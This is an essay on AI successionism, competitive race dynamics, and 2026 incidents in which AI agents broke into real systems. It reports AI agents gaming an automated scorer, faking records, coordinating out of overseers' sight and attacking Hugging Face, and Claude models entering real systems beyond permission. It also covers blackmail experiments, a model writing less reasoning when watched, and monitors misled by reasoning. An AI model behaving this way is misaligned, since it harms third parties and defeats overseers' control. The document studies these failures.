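Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the fourth step, because they think people can limit the power of a capable system. But even if all four steps are true, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton accepts that it could turn out well or badly, so he needs a separate argument for welcoming it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, then stars, then planets and life, and finally beings designed by intelligence. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and improve themselves. Sutton says in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* that people should embrace this transition "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

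However, a later or more capable stage is not necessarily a better one. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* points out that people have been able to destroy civilisation for decades. An AI might destroy humanity and still lack what it needed to flourish alone, in which case progress would end.

Whether a lasting machine civilisation would be good depends on what it was like. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* suggests looking for consciousness, separate individuals, art and curiosity. Some of these might come with intelligence. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to make them more efficiently, but it would have no obvious reason to write music. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence does not guarantee better goals.

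Sutton also says people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. Patel replies that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand the future to them. He suggests giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children, and Sutton asks whether any values are universal. If none are, it is unclear by what standard the new stage would be an advance. Sutton's other reason is that the world is now "pretty bad", but a reason to want change does not justify accepting every change.

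Moravec gives a better reason to expect decent successors. Very long-lived machines that remembered everyone they dealt with would benefit from a reputation for honesty. But concern for reputation protects those who have something to trade, and people might have little that such machines wanted. He also expects any being in space that falls behind its neighbours to be "eaten", and says this may be the usual fate of humans who wait too long to become machines. Natural selection would ultimately determine which traits survived, so decency would last only while it helped the machines that had it.

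An essay from Forethought argues that a future guided by anything close to present human values would probably miss almost all of its potential value, and considers whether AIs might discover moral truths that people haven't. This avoids equating intelligence with goodness, but the AIs would have to act on those truths as well as discover them. The essay is mainly about whether to hand over the future to AIs and leaves open when, so someone could accept its argument and still want to wait until people could check what those AIs valued.

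The idea that AI should succeed humanity still has supporters. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas attract people who build AI because they make a frightening job seem heroic. That may explain some of the appeal, but it doesn't show that the ideas are false.

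Consent is a harder problem for succession than for Bostrom's surgery, because people could lose their place even if everything went as planned. Sutton thinks it would be wrong to keep powerful AIs as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, and warns against holding them in an inferior position. But he told Patel that change should be voluntary. By that standard, machines that took over against people's wishes would be bad successors, however capable they were. Moravec's plan comes closer, since nobody has to leave Earth or become a machine. But the people who stayed would depend on the laws built into the robot companies, and Moravec expects those laws to have less and less influence on companies that lose touch with Earth.

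## Why such systems are built, and whether their builders could hold back

Sutton's case for succession starts from the claim that nobody can make all of humanity follow one plan. If he is right, even good arguments for building only tools, or for waiting, will change nothing. Companies and governments have strong reasons to build self-directed AI, but people have limited other powerful technologies.

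### Why agents earn more than tools

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that customers want things done and accept advice only as a substitute. A driver looks at a map because she wants to arrive, so a self-driving car is worth more to her than perfect directions. Having people approve each action also slows a system down. If a human trader takes up half the time of each trading decision, better software can never make the firm more than twice as fast, and a rival that removes its trader will beat it. People may also add mistakes. In chess contests where humans teamed up with programs, the humans at first improved on the programs' play, but from about 2007 the games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

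Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to study, run its own experiments and decide how long to work on each problem. An agent can always do a tool's job by taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This does not show how large the difference is, and AlphaFold needed no agency. The commercial pressure is strongest where the fastest competitor wins, as in trading, and weaker where a customer can wait for a person to check the answer. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may delay the use of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

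### AI that speeds up AI research

Agents also help their makers build the next model. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work was fully autonomous.

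The estimate measures who does the work, and a company could hand a quarter of its work to AI without moving any faster. But METR, the evaluation group, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. At that rate, a company that refused to use agents would need almost two years to match what an otherwise equal rival that used them did in one.

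The same work makes it harder for people to follow what is happening. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that a monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. In a sample week, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The company called this figure conservative because it counted as capability work anything that helped safety and capability equally. The Decoder's *anthropic says claude now writes over 90 of its code* quotes Anthropic's warning that if AI came to build its successors alone, rare faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

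### Military advantage

Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". A government that believes this will be reluctant to let its companies slow down. It will also want agents for its armed forces. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and how by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people could check only afterwards.

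*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing for military supremacy defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, the others have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The lead would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, which is when its makers would be most likely to lose control. Even a system that stayed under control could give its owners enough power to destroy the democracy they meant to protect. This is a good argument against racing for total supremacy, but a weaker one against a government that wants better drones and codebreakers, since those would neither provoke such an attack nor require such fast progress.

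### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition would push developers to neglect safety. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

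A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such enemies, with μ also at 1, both start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. That extra percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. The team loses only 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, from the lower safety level, because its own precautions matter only if it wins. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The first powerful AI then has an even chance of causing a disaster.

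Both teams would be better off if they agreed to take full precautions. Each could then expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 when both work at a safety level of 0.5. But if one team kept to full safety, the other could cut its own level to about 0.82, win two races in three and raise its expected payoff to 0.54, so each has a reason to break the agreement.

For any number of teams, n, that know nothing about anyone's capability, the result is

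Chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)

as long as μ is smaller than e × n. Otherwise every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. With μ at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
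| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are, because they can then judge when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which in a close race is very few. Extra rivals usually increase the danger too, except when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, having more teams makes the winner more likely to be a strong one that did not need to skip precautions.

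Companies now publish their AI systems' test scores, so each has a good idea of how close its rivals are. In the model, this knowledge is dangerous when teams hate to lose, but halving the enmity between two teams can reduce the danger more than hiding their results would. Governments can lower enmity, for example by having companies share their discoveries.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

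Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that teams with the greatest enmity consider a disaster no worse than a rival's victory, which matters if the disaster could be human extinction. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They model two states that each choose to race or pause, and they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

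An invented example, simpler than their model, shows why the size of the catastrophe matters. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to a state and defeat is worth 0. If either state races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe worth −3 to each. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses will win unless there is a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.45, or 0.4. A state that trusts the other to pause therefore does better by pausing too. But if it expects the other to race, it will also race, because pausing would mean certain defeat and the same risk of catastrophe.

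Roussel and colleagues find that this problem of trust is one of four possible situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each will pause whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both will race, especially when neither is ahead. In the fourth situation, the leader would rather pause, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake it. States find a pause more attractive if they doubt that superintelligence is possible, and less attractive if the winner stands to gain more.

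They admit that the room for a pause looks small now, but think it is growing because more people fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what governments fear, and in September 2026 Trump called such fears "a hoax".

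### What companies and their staff did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. In 2026 it removed this pledge from its safety charter, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone, according to Prothom Alo. OpenAI had changed its safety rules in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Both decisions fit the race model, in which a team takes fewer precautions because it expects the others to do the same.

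In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a coordinated slowdown would need. This was a more modest request than the demand for a slowdown that some news stories described, and people who disagreed about whether to slow down at all could sign it.

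After an alarming incident, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, an expensive step that few AI companies had taken, and then resumed under tighter controls. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers who tested one of those models, Astra, found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. The researchers informed OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but the company released it anyway. The halt shows that a company can pause briefly, but the release suggests that doubt about a model's safety is not enough to keep it off the market.

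On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He said the companies were "locked in a race to get there first", and that Anthropic believed it had to build the technology itself because nobody else would act responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, but added that the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The computing professor Hussein Abbass called such percentages "absolutely unscientific". Even if he is right, Hubinger's estimate is good evidence that people who believe AI is seriously dangerous will still build it if they expect someone else to build it less carefully.

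Anthropic went further on 30 November. Reuters reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition shortens safety delays, since the company would accept a wait several times as long if its rivals had to wait too.

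Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work during the 14 days. Anthropic's customers noticed nothing, because it released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale documents, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

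### Slowing down together

Amodei set out a plan for a wider slowdown in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises. Every leading company would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help because competition law restricts such deals. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with China. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He does not want a full stop, and Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

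The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division quickly endorsed the plan, but both of the governments it depends on rejected it. Trump refused new rules, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The newspaper had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei is asking China to agree to slow down while also seeking to keep it behind by restricting its access to advanced chips.

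The hardest problem is checking that everyone complies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the plan with nuclear treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests, because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The later SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles, which satellites could count. Nobody can measure how fast an AI company's models improve themselves, and from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

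Evaluators inside the companies could see the difference. They could report on safety without raising the danger in the race model, provided they kept each company's progress from its rivals. But Zvi writes that companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, to protect trade secrets. The Chinese and American governments would have even more to hide from each other. Established companies might also use the rules to keep out new competitors, and any delay would postpone whatever cures AI might bring.

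### Bans and how people might win them

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. The American Enterprise Institute replied that such a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a superintelligence plan backed by over $53 billion. The objection about China's advantage is strong against a ban in one country, but it does not apply to a ban that China also follows.

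A worldwide ban would also have a problem, because nobody has explained what would count as consensus. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn most about safety once they have the real system, a ban could prevent them from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. The ban might then last indefinitely while people kept dying of diseases that AI could have cured.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne think humanity may need a permanent ban on research into advanced AI. According to Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, the three argue that the public will support a ban only after seeing AI do harm, so safety work that prevents small accidents may make a final catastrophe more likely. They suggest that campaigners might do better to let accidents happen and then use them to press for a ban.

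Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is hard to justify letting people be seriously harmed for the sake of a ban that may never come. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was too strong to stop, so there might be no accident early enough to prompt a ban. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial test of the strategy. It alarmed many people and led to a short halt, a petition and several lawsuits, but no government banned research in response. A deadlier accident might have a greater effect, but the ethical objection to waiting for one is also stronger.

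Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on anger about jobs instead. If AI suddenly put many people out of work, unions and small businesses could campaign for a ban in many countries at once, and voters who have never worried about extinction would have a reason to support them. Gradual job losses would not have this effect, because workers who lose their jobs gradually tend to blame themselves and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore consider supporting faster automation in the short run. They argue that this is less objectionable than allowing accidents, since society already lets firms replace workers with machines.

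Their plan could fail in several ways. Mass unemployment could bring an authoritarian government to power or give skilled people a motive to misuse AI, and either would make an international ban harder. Workers who learned that campaigners had helped speed up automation would be unlikely to trust them. Dangerous systems might also arrive before the backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will not keep paying for better models unless companies can sell the existing ones, so automation should come first. But automation and dangerous systems can easily arrive together, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous before most employers had found a use for them.

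### Courts and voluntary promises

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the danger. Unlike a petition, a court order would bind the companies. But a Californian judge has no power over developers in China, and the case may lead companies to keep quiet about risks.

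The White House has chosen voluntary commitments, and Trump and the companies signed an accord on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. These measures cause little delay and could make accidents less likely. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome, as Anthropic did with its pledge to halt. Auditors can also report that a company is going too fast but have no power to slow it down.

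### Whether restraint has worked before

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Researchers complied until a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US government issued guidelines the following year. Scientists can therefore stop promising work before anyone has been hurt. But the pause was short, few of the researchers had businesses that depended on the work, and the government paid for much of it and could withdraw the money. AI companies pay for their own research and have investors to satisfy.

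Human cloning is a better precedent for a lasting ban. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, yet nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Many countries forbid human cloning, and most people find the idea repellent. Scientists also give up little by holding back, because a cloned child would bring them little profit and no military advantage.

Nuclear weapons offered an enormous military advantage, and governments built them. Many of the scientists who worked on the American bomb joined because they feared that Germany would get one first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany had no serious prospect of building one, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving the project for that reason. So a race can continue after the rival has dropped out. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many others could build them,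 and the United States and Russia have far fewer than they had in the 1980s. Governments achieved this after everyone had seen what the weapons did. Restraint that came that late would not help with AI if the first uncontrolled system could not be stopped.

These cases show that people do not always build whatever they can. But none involves a technology that is as profitable and as hard to inspect as AI and also promises military power. The most advanced AI models do need huge numbers of specialised chips, which makes control easier. Roussel and colleagues treat the race as one between two states because so few places have enough computing power and skilled people. Inspectors could count the chips and find the data centres, even if they could not see from outside what the machines were doing.

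### What would show that restraint can hold

Every halt so far has been short, and the company involved has decided by itself when to end it. The evidence that companies can hold back would be better if one stayed stopped after a rival released a stronger model, and outside evaluators confirmed that it had not resumed training. Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January 2027, so its decision then will be an early test. If it extends the delay even though it is losing customers, at least one company is more willing to hold back than the race model predicts.

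An agreement between companies would pass a harder test if evaluators caught one company breaking the limits, a government punished it, and the others still complied. The strongest evidence that states can hold back would be the United States and China admitting each other's inspectors to their largest data centres. The view that nobody can hold back for long would gain support if more companies wrote exceptions into their safety rules, or if the American government dropped its demand for audits whenever a Chinese model came close to matching American ones.

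## Whether AI agents serve the goals people give them

A race to build AI agents would be much less dangerous if the agents reliably did what people wanted. In 2026, agents from leading companies broke into the computers of organisations that nobody had meant them to attack. People now disagree mainly about why. An agent may be reckless about the harm it does while pursuing its task. It may be trying to get a high score rather than the result the score is supposed to measure. Or it may have lasting goals of its own, which would be the most worrying explanation.

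### Staged experiments

In 2025 Anthropic found that leading models would take harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. It used the term "agentic misalignment" for when a model pursues its own motive against the user's instructions. A follow-up in 2026 looked at less dramatic misconduct, such as altering records, hiding a change to a program or mislabelling a transcript.

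Critics object that such scenarios are contrived, because giving a model the means of blackmail also suggests to it that blackmail is expected. Anthropic's own explanation partly supports them. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. If so, the model was to some extent playing a familiar character, though a person it blackmailed could still be harmed. Anthropic also says that its newer models no longer behave this way. This is good evidence that developers can remove a fault once they have found it, but not much evidence about faults that nobody has thought to test for.

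Another experiment relied less on storytelling. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on coding exercises from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools without being trained or told to. The paper's title attributes the change to reward hacking, so cheating on exercises may lead to worse behaviour.

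### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the agents' full ability. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

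Some of the tasks were probably impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on its working systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

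The agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's automatic scorer would have accepted it. But they had read a published paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look like an honest solution, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

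METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked, and used an AI model to sort the reasons they gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared computers or login details | 66 |
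| To see what turned up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer in about 60% of them and to find solutions or records in about 30%. METR's staff did not have time to check this classification closely, but both motives concern the test.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined in. A few held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this an attempt to manipulate a real person. When METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, it found at most six agents that had considered alerting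 a human and none that had done so.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. One still had plenty of computing time left when others urged it to end its run for the sake of an experiment. It decided that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they may have thought they had little to lose. OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams, and it found that some had learned during training to cooperate through improvised channels and had earned rewards for it.

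The agents did try to deceive, but they rarely targeted people. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests of a way to fool the automatic scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead people were the harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files and code they sent to Hugging Face.

### How OpenAI explains the attack

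OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistence, messages from other agents and habits that its own training had strengthened. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's reviews found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack. They also found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems became more common in one run used to train the main model involved. The longer an agent could work on a problem, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

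In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to break into such systems when they received the instructions used in its commercial products. This is reassuring for customers, but less so about what the agents had learned, because their good behaviour depended heavily on those instructions.

Nobody tried to stop the agents in time, so the incident does not show whether they would have resisted. They had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, where agents were already using a message board. The people on call advised that the run could continue. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. As in Wiener's problem with off switches, people did not step in before the machines had acted, although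 in this case the people in charge had several weeks of warning signs.

METR's account has serious limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed with the company on seven questions to answer, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. It sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because investigators could trace almost all of a random sample of messages to their writers, but the conclusions about motive are less certain.

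### Claude's attacks on real systems

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also broken into real systems. After searching about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, Anthropic added a fourth incident in September and published a longer analysis. All four incidents happened during security exercises built by the same outside company. In each exercise, Claude was instructed to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

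In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. The library removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Claude then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped attacking when it discovered the mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

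In July Anthropic had described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. By September its researchers doubted that this belief was an innocent mistake. They restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger evidence made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

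Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever interpretation let them continue. It found no goal beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. This looks more like a person ignoring warning signs to finish a job than a plot against humanity.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it access, so the setup error does not explain every incident. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

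### Reproducing the behaviour

Anthropic also rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and tested several models in them. In one, an agent could complete the exercise only by attacking something outside the permitted area. In another, agents could finish ordinary coding work only by leaving their sandbox, the sealed environment they ran in. A third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

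| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 80% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, trained to cheat | – | – | 38% |

The last row is the best evidence about causes. The ordinary version of Opus 4.8 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, whereas a version that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat attacked it in more than a third of runs. The zeros are weaker evidence, because a model may behave differently in a simplified simulation. The 30% figures have the same problem, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

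One of Anthropic's training decisions also seems to have contributed to the problem. The company made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on exercises that taught appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, its researchers gave a half-trained copy of the model a wider range of such exercises. The copy's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but they may be tempted not to when customers prefer a model that never gives up.

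### How strong the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure, such as real deception and not a memorised pattern.
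- Content validity is whether it covers the whole of the property.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the test.

An "insufficient" rating on any of the three made a study's evidence "speculative". If most of its ratings were cautious, its finding counted as "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its direction. Only a study with mostly good ratings could support a stronger verdict.

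The reviewers rated six of the properties as weakly plausible: agency, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Deception had the broadest evidence. Studies of whether AI can copy itself without help had conflicting results, so the reviewers called that evidence speculative. They rated situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as weakly implausible.

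The review's overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible", which grades the evidence and does not mean that the danger is improbable. The studies' most common weakness was external validity, on which none earned a high rating. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out every model involved in the 2026 incidents.

Those incidents largely overcome the complaint about realism for reward hacking, since the attack on Hugging Face was unscripted and the victim was a real company. They are weaker evidence of deception, because the agents mainly tried to fool a scorer. They provide almost no evidence of self-preservation, and the agents that ended their own runs to help others are evidence against it. The attacks by OpenAI's agents and by Claude also took place in hacking tests with safeguards switched off, and several involved impossible tasks, so they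 are a poor basis for estimating how often an office assistant would misbehave.

Real incidents also lack the controlled comparisons that experiments provide. Investigators cannot tell from the record alone what the agents would have done with solvable tasks or without the message board. Simulations such as Anthropic's can provide those comparisons but are less realistic. Uuk and colleagues warn that this lack of realism may be unavoidable when studying the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would let a system actually try to escape. Evidence about those properties may therefore stay weak until something goes wrong.

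Testing before release is becoming less informative for another reason. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, classes loss of control as a risk from malfunctions. It warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Mythos 5, by contrast, treated the real world as a test. Both problems make test results a weaker guide to later behaviour, since a model may behave well because it recognises a test, or behave badly in real use because it mistakes it for one.

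Whether any of the incidents was a loss of control depends on the definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two. The first *International AI Safety Report* defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". None of the 2026 incidents comes close to that, since Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI could have shut its agents down at any time, but it was not reliably directing them while they attacked another company without its knowledge.

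### Reading a model's reasoning and its internal activity

Most of what investigators know about agents' motives comes from the reasoning the agents write down as they work, which is useful but can mislead. Anthropic tested one of its AI-based monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, but about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results. With the reasoning included, the monitor had treated the attack as permitted because Claude repeatedly said that everything was simulated.

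Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by studying a model's internal activity directly. It gave weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it, and that the internal research model had explained away evidence to continue. Anthropic used these results only alongside other methods, such as restarting the models and questioning them, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. Interpretability results can therefore strengthen or weaken a suspicion about a model's motives, but they cannot yet prove that a model has no hidden goals.

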